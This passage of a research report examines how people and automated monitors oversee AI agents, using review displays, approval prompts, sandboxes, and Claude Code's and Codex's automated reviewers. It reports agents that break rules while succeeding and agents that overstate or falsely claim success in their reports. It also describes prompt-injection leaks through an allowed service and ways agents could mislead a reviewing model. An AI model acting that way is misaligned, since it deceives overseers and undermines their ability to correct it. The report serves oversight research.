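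The opposite case, a good result reached by breaking a rule, is harder to notice because nothing has visibly gone wrong. Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026), in *BABA-Bench*, measured how often this happens in 47 simulated cases where an agent helps a patient get care, for example by finding out which insurer will pay for a walker. Their software checked every action as the agent took it. Of 1,974 runs by 14 models, 921 reached all the required outcomes, but 254 of those (28%) broke at least one rule, and a reviewer who saw only the final state would have passed them all. In 164 runs the agent lacked a permission it needed, in 126 it acted or sent a message without the necessary evidence, and in 88 it did something prohibited.

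Such rates depend heavily on which rules the researchers count. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found violations in about 27% of GPT-5's successful runs and in 78% of a Mistral model's successes on airline tasks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score. But one violation it counted was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which happened in 128 of 140 runs and often makes no difference to the result.

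The invoice reviewer needs to see the outcome to decide whether this payment should stand. They also need to see the process, which is a better guide to later payments, because an agent that pays the right account without checking it will also pay a fraudster's account.

### The Microsoft Research studies

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Its screen shows the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots of the browser.

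In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once: add a Hawaiian pizza to a shopping cart, collect tuna appetizer recipes from a website, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Although participants could correct the agent as it worked, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza order, 5 of 10 at the recipe collection and 10 of 12 at the aquarium calculation.

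The errors were small but changed the result. In six aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three arrived at the correct answer. Another participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart, and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Participants found the trace wordy, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. The study tested only one display, so it doesn't show how many of these errors a better display would have exposed.

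For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display was a short written account with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The specification listed requirements and assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be right, for example that a search for Friday's train fares covered only Friday. An assumption is a choice the agent made where the task left room, for example that the family wouldn't bring guests.

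Participants judged finished runs and could answer "correct", "incorrect", or "too little information to tell". For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "too little information to tell" as a right answer. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
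| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

This is weak evidence that the specification works best. Each display had its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong outputs, so a single easy task could explain the specification's lead. People also spent the most time with the specification, though the times include thinking aloud.

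People's explanations are more useful than the percentages. Those who accepted a wrong output often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible plan but hides the step that the agent carried out badly. It is still useful to review the process with specific questions, such as whether the agent checked the account before paying, because a reviewer can answer them from the trace. With only a general impression that the steps make sense, a reviewer can miss a serious error.

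Participants also disliked losing the context. They went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, four times when using the flowchart and twice when using the citations. On average they liked the full trace least of the four displays, but the eight people asked about verification ranked it most helpful for that.

### A faster display that caught no more errors

The third study tested a display that combined the specification with the full trace. Selecting a requirement or assumption took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had completed it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, and a red cross if something contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four runs with this display and four with the original trace, at about five minutes per run. Half of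 the outputs were wrong.

With the new display, 37 of 48 judgments were correct (77%), compared with 35 of 48 (73%) with the original. The published averages are detailed enough to work out where the two extra correct judgments came from.

| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong output | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
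| Confidence when accepting a right output (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The improvement therefore came entirely from two correct outputs that people no longer rejected. The new display didn't increase the number of errors caught.

The change in confidence may matter more. With the original trace, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong output than when they accepted a right one, but with the new display they were about equally confident in both cases. The new display would therefore make it nearly useless to have a second person check reviewers' least confident approvals.

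Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report their results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of the typical spread of the data:

$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}}-\bar{x}_{\text{original}}}{s}.$$

Here the two averages are for the new and original displays, s is the standard deviation, and J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. When people accepted wrong outputs, their average confidence differed by 1.18 points between the displays. With a standard deviation of about 1.35 and a J of 0.96, g is about 0.84, close to the 0.85 that the researchers calculated from unrounded data. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

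| Result | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to catch a wrong output | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide because the samples are small. The true effect on accuracy could be a medium-sized loss or a large gain, and the time saved could be due to chance. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. It also treats 22 answers as independent, although they came from at most 12 people, so the real uncertainty is greater.

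The participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life. If so, people would catch fewer errors with either display in ordinary use, and the difference between the displays could change.

### Why green check marks may mislead

In these studies, researchers wrote the requirements, check marks and highlights by hand, based on the agent's trace. If the agent wrongly recorded in its trace that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a green check mark, which could make the agent's mistake look like the result of an independent check.

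One participant said of the check marks, "It just seems like it's 100% confident". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks contributed to the false confidence, but they didn't test the same list without them. The explanation is plausible, since volunteers who searched mammograms also missed more cancers when they saw a message that an image showed no cancer.

A commercial product would need software to write the lists, which could add errors. *The Art of Building Verifiers* reports that language models often invent requirements that aren't in the task. When a model writes the criteria and scores the run in one step, it also tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did. The researchers therefore had the model write the list from the task alone, before it saw the run. The invoice company has an easier job, because a person can write one list that covers most payments.

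### Showing the pages behind an answer

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) reports a similar result with a different display. The team first examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only a quarter of the steps contained anything a person would need to verify the answer. The rest were failed attempts, abandoned searches and navigation. Their software picks out the web pages that support the answer, opens them as the agent saw them, with the same filters and search terms, and shows the relevant text in red.

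Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and corrected any they thought were wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers and a display with source links for the other four, and could open the list of the agent's steps in either. When they ended up with the correct answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. When the agent was wrong, they found the correct answer in 19 of 28 attempts (68%) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (61%) without it, a difference well within chance. Their average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it.

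Both teams' displays made people faster and more confident but did not measurably improve their accuracy. Faster review is still useful if the company uses the saved time to read more runs. But some HANSEL users checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) had 26 researchers edit AI-written text about scientific papers. The display split each AI answer into claims, matched the claims to passages in the papers, and showed which claims lacked support and what the answer had left out. Participants trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, but they relied on its text just as much, judging by how much of it they changed. The paper suggests time pressure and the effort of checking as reasons. Reviewers' stated trust in an agent is therefore a poor guide to how carefully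 they check it.

### What agents leave out of their reports

Many people read only the report an agent writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these reports with the logs of thousands of real programming sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

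A summary has to leave out most actions, so leaving them out doesn't prove that the reports were bad. A better test is whether a reader can learn what matters from them. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 37 programming tasks and 4,799 questions about what had happened, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. A language model answered the same questions from different material.

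| What the model could read | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record of the run | 92.7% |

The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly. The information was available, but a supervisor would have had to know what to ask. In one run, the agent discovered that its change could cause a server error for certain users who changed their password and then opened the site on another device. It didn't describe these conditions in its progress reports.

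The gap remained when the work succeeded. At the end of 30 runs in which hidden tests confirmed the repair, the model answered 57% of the questions from the reports and 92% from the full record. The gap was also about 36 points for questions that two language models both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions. No people took part as readers, though, and a person might care about fewer of these details or use the reports differently.

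Reports can also improve without getting longer. When human annotators examined a sample of the missing information, the largest category was things the report mentioned in too little detail to answer the question. Adding another bare mention made no measurable difference. But when a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, the share of correct answers rose by about eight percentage points. For an invoice, "the account ends in 2291; the supplier's record lists 7730" is only a little longer than "verified the supplier" but gives the reviewer much more information.

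Reports can also make a run look more orderly than it was. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when an agent departed from its stated plan, the sequence of actions in its report tended to match the plan more closely than what it had done. This measure is rough because a typical report contains only four claims. But the result suggests that a reviewer most needs the log when the agent has departed from its plan, because that is when the report is least likely to show what the agent did.

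### Claims that the record doesn't support

Some reports are wrong as well as incomplete. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim about the work in 37% of them. They also sorted 339 such claims that agents had admitted to after a user objected, and found that in 69% the agent had overstated what it had achieved.

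Most of these claims had some basis in fact. One agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had succeeded on the previous version. Another agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". A reviewer who saw a passing result beside either claim would probably have accepted it. The screen therefore has to show what a check examined and when, as well as whether it passed.

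How often agents make such claims varies widely with the sample. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that agents claimed success with fake evidence in 26% of failed runs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations in 12 short runs each, and most never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut. A company needs to measure the rate for its own agent and tasks.

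Software can check some claims against the log. The detector that Yang and colleagues built from their list of common problems caught 87% of the bad claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were bad. The same AI model, given only a one-sentence request, caught 60%. The published rates imply that about a fifth of all claims were bad. If only one claim in a hundred were bad, about 28% of the detector's flags would be correct.

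A weaker checker can be worse than none if the interface shows its verdicts as check marks. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether logs supported agents' claims. On a sample of 99, it judged 67% of the claims supported, while a person judged only 36% supported. They did not use this measure in their conclusions.

### Layers of detail

*AgentGUI* offers several views of the same run instead of only a summary or only a trace. An activity feed separates the agent's reasoning from its tool calls and their results. A timeline shows how long each part took. Other views show the commands the agent ran and a technical log of every call to the AI model. Reviewers can also open the files the agent produced.

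In the test of AgentGUI, eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and about another in an existing viewer. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the other viewer. One score of 50% with the other viewer explains part of the accuracy gap.

People taking the quiz were told where to look for facts, such as how long a step took or which files the agent had produced. They didn't have to decide whether a run was wrong. An invoice reviewer might quickly find when the agent opened the supplier's record but not realize that the agent should have questioned the new account number.

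### A screen for the invoice reviewer

These studies support giving reviewers a list of requirements and assumptions that links to the raw evidence. The table shows what such a list might contain for a suspicious payment.

| Item | What the screen shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The amount matches the order | $8,000 on the invoice and $8,000 on the order | Same |
| The account belongs to the supplier | Account ending in 2291 on the invoice and 7730 in the supplier's record | Contradicted |
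| The goods arrived | A search of the warehouse records that returned nothing | Unknown: not found |
| The price matches the contract | No record that the agent opened the contract | Unknown: not checked |
| The new account is genuine | The email announcing the change, which the agent accepted without confirmation | Assumed |

Each entry should open the original invoice, database reply or email, not the agent's description of it. The software should save a copy of the record as it was during the run, because a live record can change afterwards. If the agent says it checked something and the log contains no such action, the interface should flag the mismatch. HANSEL makes this kind of gap easy to see. When one agent answered a question about bars in Philadelphia from memory, HANSEL had no supporting pages to display.

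"Contradicted" and "unknown" need separate labels because they call for different responses. If the account numbers conflict, the reviewer should stop the payment and call the supplier on a number already on file. If the delivery record is missing, the goods may just be late, and the reviewer can ask the warehouse. Participants in the second Microsoft study said they valued seeing what the agent couldn't find, which the flowchart and the citations didn't show.

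The interface should list the agent's assumptions, because they often determine the answer without looking like errors. In the first study, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents could pay a different price, and only two participants noticed. For routine payments, the list should be short and start with the assumptions that could cost the most.

Like the label "account changed" suggested earlier, the word "same" is not a verdict, so it should cause less false confidence than a green check mark. This is a reasonable guess based on the third study, but nobody has tested it. Researchers also haven't separately tested the effects of listing assumptions, showing failed searches or distinguishing "contradicted" from "unknown". The third study tested all of these together and found no increase in errors caught, so a helpful feature could have offset a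 harmful one.

Isolating them would take larger studies with a more realistic mix of runs. Reliably detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 70% would take about 140 judgments of wrong runs for each display, compared with 24 in the third study. At least half of the outputs were wrong in the second and third Microsoft studies and in the HANSEL study, while only 1% of the invoice runs are faulty. People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, and a reviewer who has seen "same" on every line of the last 90 payments may no longer open the evidence behind it.

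## Which approvals to ask for, and which clicks are wasted

Asking for fewer approvals might keep reviewers more attentive, but only if the company drops the least useful ones.

### The value of a click

An approval prompt prevents harm only if the action is faulty, the reviewer notices, and refusing the action avoids a loss. Let p be the chance that the action is faulty, q the chance that the reviewer catches the fault, and L the loss that a refusal avoids. If the prompt costs c in time and attention, it is a wasted click when

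$$p\,q\,L < c.$$

At the pay assumed earlier, an approval that takes the reviewer 20 seconds costs about 22 cents. Suppose the invoice agent asks to read a file of purchase orders. There might be a 1 in 10,000 chance that it shouldn't read the file, a 50% chance that the reviewer would notice, and $20 of harm if it does. The expected benefit of the approval is then a tenth of a cent, and its cost is over 200 times that.

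Suppose the agent asks to change a supplier's bank details before an $8,000 payment, and 2% of such changes are fraudulent. With the same reviewer, the expected benefit of a review is $80. The reviewer could also phone the supplier, which would take ten minutes, or about $6.70 of their time. If the call raised the chance of catching a fraud from 50% to 90%, it would add $64 to the expected benefit.

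These inputs are guesses, but both conclusions would hold even if any one of them were wrong by a factor of ten. The type of action alone doesn't determine whether a prompt is justified, though. Reading a file would justify one if the potential harm were above about $4,400, as it might be for a file of banking passwords.

A click can also be worthless because the reviewer can't tell whether the action is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically showing a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. Removing such a prompt saves time but doesn't make the action any safer. It would be better to show the effect, or to block the action if the reviewer lacks the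 knowledge to judge it.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's newer post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many users click without reading.

Neither figure proves this by itself. If 93% of the agent's actions are fine, a careful reviewer who refuses all the others approves 93%. Someone who refuses 7% of prompts at random, without reading any, also approves 93%. If b is the base rate, and H and F are the shares of faulty and good actions that the user refuses, the approval rate is

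$$A = b(1-H) + (1-b)(1-F).$$

A alone doesn't determine the other three. Even a reviewer that can't get tired may approve nearly everything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the software checking the actions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of them.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Users are clearly willing to object, but a plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe plan just because they prefer another approach.

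Anthropic's newer post describes an experiment that provides much better evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

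This supports the premise that scrutiny of approval prompts declines. Earlier evidence for that came from other kinds of work. The catch rates may be lower than in ordinary use, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may also have been faster, less careful workers to begin with. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative that it compared the testers with.

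If the decline is real, it gives a rough dollar cost for the attention each prompt uses. A fall of 12 points over 50 prompts is about a quarter of a point per prompt. If the reviewer will later face a change of bank details with an expected loss of $160, each earlier prompt adds about 40 cents to that loss, nearly twice the cost of the 20 seconds.

### How users get around prompts

Many users bypass approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which permits almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all approval prompts switched off.

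Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Some of the users in these reports faced hundreds of prompts per session. We can't tell from these reports how much automatic approval raises the risk, because people rarely report runs where nothing went wrong.

Given these habits, a company considering whether to drop a prompt should compare the result with the review users actually do. Many users who receive too many prompts end up reviewing nothing, even though careful review of every action may be the safest arrangement.

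### Sandboxes and allow-lists

A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer in which an agent can work without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one with two boundaries, both enforced by the operating system:

- The agent can change files only in the folder it is working in.
- It can reach the internet only through a program that lets it contact approved sites and asks the user about new ones.

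The sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access. An agent with unrestricted internet access could send out a password file, and an agent that could change any file could break out of the sandbox and then reach the internet. Both limits also apply to any script or program the agent starts.

Sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. That figure doesn't show whether sandboxing reduced harm or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

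A sandbox can also leak data through the sites it allows. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw that outsiders found in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Its sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. A malicious file with hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could therefore make Claude upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only the key issued for the current session.

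For the invoice company, a sandbox could remove the prompts for reading invoices and matching orders, since those actions have no effects outside it. It can't make a payment safe, because a payment is meant to have an effect outside the sandbox.

An allow-list names actions that never need approval. Narrow entries, such as running a code formatter, do little harm, but broad ones can defeat the purpose of asking for approval. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's list let Codex start another copy of itself with approvals turned off.

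Limits on single actions can also fail when an agent repeats the action. In simulations from *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a payment into smaller ones always got around a limit on single payments, but never a limit on the total. The invoice company should therefore require a second signature when the agent's total payments to a supplier over some period exceed $10,000.

### Approvals that cover several actions

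A permission can carry over to similar actions, as when a user clicks "don't ask again". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such permissions silently widen what the agent may do. The company can limit them to one supplier, one account number, a maximum amount and an expiry date. Carried-over permissions save more prompts when the work is repetitive. They made no difference in the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?*, because no task repeated a similar action. They should save far more prompts at the invoice company, where most suppliers bill every month.

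Software can also predict what a user would allow. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations. They trained a system on each person's earlier choices and those of similar people, and it predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Without any history for the person, it got 66.9% right, and choices from one to four earlier requests added 10.8 points. When it answered only if confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left many decisions to the user.

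A prediction counts as correct here if it matches the person's choice, which may be a mistake. Wu and colleagues found that participants often allowed too much or too little. A system that learned from a reviewer who approves everything would predict that reviewer's choices almost perfectly without catching any request that should be denied.

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one. This works well when the likely mistake is a bad approach. But a reviewer could reasonably approve the plan "match the order, check the bank details and pay" for a fraudulent invoice, because the agent finds the altered account number only during the run. The agent should ask again if it departs from the plan or finds something the plan didn't anticipate.

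A batch puts many similar requests on one screen. The invoice reviewer might see 40 payments in a table, with the usual and current account numbers side by side, and approve them together. If each batch takes two minutes, reviewing 1,000 payments a week takes 50 minutes instead of five and a half hours. But a single careless click can release 40 payments, so the software should keep any payment with a new account or an odd amount out of the batch and request approval for it separately. Payments also have to wait until the batch is full, so batching suits invoices better than urgent requests.

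### Asking once, at the right step

At SAS, Beck proposed asking for one approval per run, at its most critical point. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues studied where to place such checks. They first watched eight people supervise agents. The common pattern was to check the result, look back through the steps for the first mistake, correct it, and have the agent redo everything after it. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

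A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a run has 20 one-minute steps, each with a 3% chance of going wrong, and every step from the first mistake onward is useless. With a check only at the end, the agent wastes about 5.2 minutes per run on average. Adding a check after step 10 reduces this to about 3 minutes, so the extra check saves time overall if it takes less than about 2.2 minutes. Each further check saves less, and eventually a check takes longer than the work it saves.

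Zhou and colleagues built a fuller model of this kind, which also accounts for the time people need to find and correct a mistake. They tested it with 48 people who supervised agents and corrected their errors. Tasks took 13.5% less time when the model placed the checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the model's placement.

The model minimizes time, so it suits mistakes that an agent can fix by redoing the work. When a mistake could send money to a fraudster, the best time to ask for approval is just before the payment. By then the agent has found the account number and finished its checks, so the prompt can show the evidence, and a refusal can still prevent the loss. If the prompt came earlier, the reviewer would have to approve a payment before anyone knew its details.

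### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode lets software answer most approval prompts instead of a person. It sorts actions into three tiers, as Anthropic explains:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, except that auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit almost any code.
2. Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can see and undo them later.
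3. An AI model checks everything else, including commands, internet requests and changes to files outside the project.

The third tier has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it goes over the same material again in the second stage, this time reasoning step by step. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower check rarely runs.

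The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent could use explanations to persuade the model to approve an action, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed, and tool results could include instructions hidden in a web page.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

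| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions let through | Artificial leaks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 20 but more than doubles the misses. It can't catch anything the first stage let through, so adding it can only raise the miss rate. With just 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

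In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An approval prompt is useful in these cases because the user knows what they agreed to, while the software can only infer it. At the invoice company, an instruction to pay a supplier doesn't authorize a change to the supplier's bank details.

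When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it has to ask the user. So after a false alarm, the agent usually makes one more attempt without interrupting the user.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943. A person who clicks through prompts adds almost nothing to a good automated check, at least for commands this obviously dangerous.

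Results from real use show the same pattern but are harder to interpret. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm.

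Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked auto mode with artificial examples. After Anthropic improved auto mode, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves, and says auto mode may be a step backward for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

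### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, starts from the sandbox. Codex works freely inside it, and a separate agent reviews any action that would reach outside. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, but Codex found a safer way | 4 |
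| Denied, and Codex asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions outside the sandbox, while Auto-review did so for three. The sandbox also prevented many interruptions, since most actions never needed approval.

In tests with artificial examples, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of three kinds of attack that used hidden instructions. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because each company wrote its own tests. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer. Auto-review never reviews harmful actions inside the sandbox, and an agent could make a harmful request look harmless by disguising its purpose.

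### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each prompt makes a reviewer less careful, asking about more actions could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simple model. A reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\; 1-0.02\times\max(0,\ \ell-C)\bigr),$$

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points per review. It is 60% at the 45th review, reaches 20% at the 65th, and stays there.

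Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. An AI model or fixed rules scored the risk of each action, and the reviewer saw only those above a chosen threshold. Actions below the threshold went ahead without review, even if they were dangerous.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the reviewer sees everything |
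|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% at the best setting. Each additional prompt gives the reviewer a chance to catch a dangerous action but makes them less reliable on later prompts. Past a certain point, this loss of reliability lets through more dangerous actions than the additional prompts catch.

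Turan makes clear that the fatigue curve is an assumption, and the result follows largely from it. Anthropic's testers did become less careful, but they caught only about 17% of dangerous commands at the start, while the model's reviewer starts by catching all of them. The mix of actions is also unusual, with two-thirds of them dangerous. The model shows that asking for approval less often could be safer, but a company can't use it to decide how many prompts to show.

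The order of the reviews also matters in this model. If the reviewer with a capacity of 25 saw all 83 dangerous actions before any harmless ones, only about 37% of the dangerous actions would pass, which is better than the best setting in the table. Achieving that order would take a perfect risk score, but the result suggests that a company should put its riskiest items early in the reviewer's day before it worries about the exact number of reviews.

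### Equal accuracy, unequal need for review

The number of prompts a company needs also depends on how well it can predict which actions are faulty. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated how confident it was in its answer. A rule then determined which answers to accept and which to pass to a clinician.

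GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly on its own, and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability with human help, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 questions. Stated confidence is more useful for deciding what to review if it is lower on the wrong answers.

Reviewing a third of the answers to gain about three points seems like a lot of review for a small gain. Part of the reason is that the rule had to beat the target by some margin, because Chatrath and colleagues chose it on one set of cases and then required statistical evidence on another set that it met the target. The calculation also assumes that the quality of human review stays the same. If clinicians became careless when they had many answers to check, the system that needed more review would be affected more.

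The same comparison would be useful for the invoice agent. A company choosing between two agents with the same error rate should prefer the one whose errors are easier to predict, because the reviewer will waste fewer clicks.

### Where the saved effort goes

The fifth premise was that people put the effort they save on routine approvals into the remaining ones. The most direct test so far, Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found the opposite. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and another relied on an AI model to review them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information,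 deleting things, and reading private data.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the AI model. The rules did not reliably save people time once Yan included the time needed to set them.

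Most people hadn't used the rules to decide anything in advance, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Overreach got through 148 times in this group, and people had approved 133 of those cases themselves.

In the published counts, five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and went ahead automatically, and none of the five was overreach. The design therefore removed harmless prompts, as the argument for directing attention recommends, and overreach made up a larger share of the remaining prompts. Yet people using this design approved at least 58% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with about 40% in the group that saw every action.

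Setting rules may have made people feel protected and so look less carefully at the prompts that still came through. Judging all 18 actions, including the ordinary ones, may also have given the other group a better sense of what the user had asked for. The groups differed in several ways, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer prompts. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, in which case cutting some would save little effort.

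Anthropic found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. The added interruptions show that users are still involved, but not that they catch more harmful actions, because the reasons for interrupting are mostly unrelated to danger. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

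In the experiment with dangerous commands, testers caught about 17% early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. This suggests that even if a company cut prompts enough to keep reviewers at that rate, they would still miss about five in six dangerous commands. People might do better if they knew that every remaining prompt was there for a reason, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported whether users of their automated modes read the few remaining prompts more carefully.

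A company can't assume, then, that reviewers will shift their attention to the approvals that need it, but it can assign time for those approvals. Suppose the invoice company drops the prompt for payments that match an order and go to an account it has paid before, which leaves 40 of the 1,000. The five and a half hours previously spent on prompts would allow more than eight minutes for each of the 40, enough to phone the supplier about a new account. To make sure the call happens, the screen could require the reviewer to enter who confirmed the account, and on which phone number, before the payment goes out.

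## How to test whether review works, and how to keep reviewers attentive

If the invoice company requires the reviewer to enter who confirmed each new account, it will have a record of phone calls but still won't know how many bad payments go out. A reviewer can read, click and make phone calls, and feel careful, but still miss faults.

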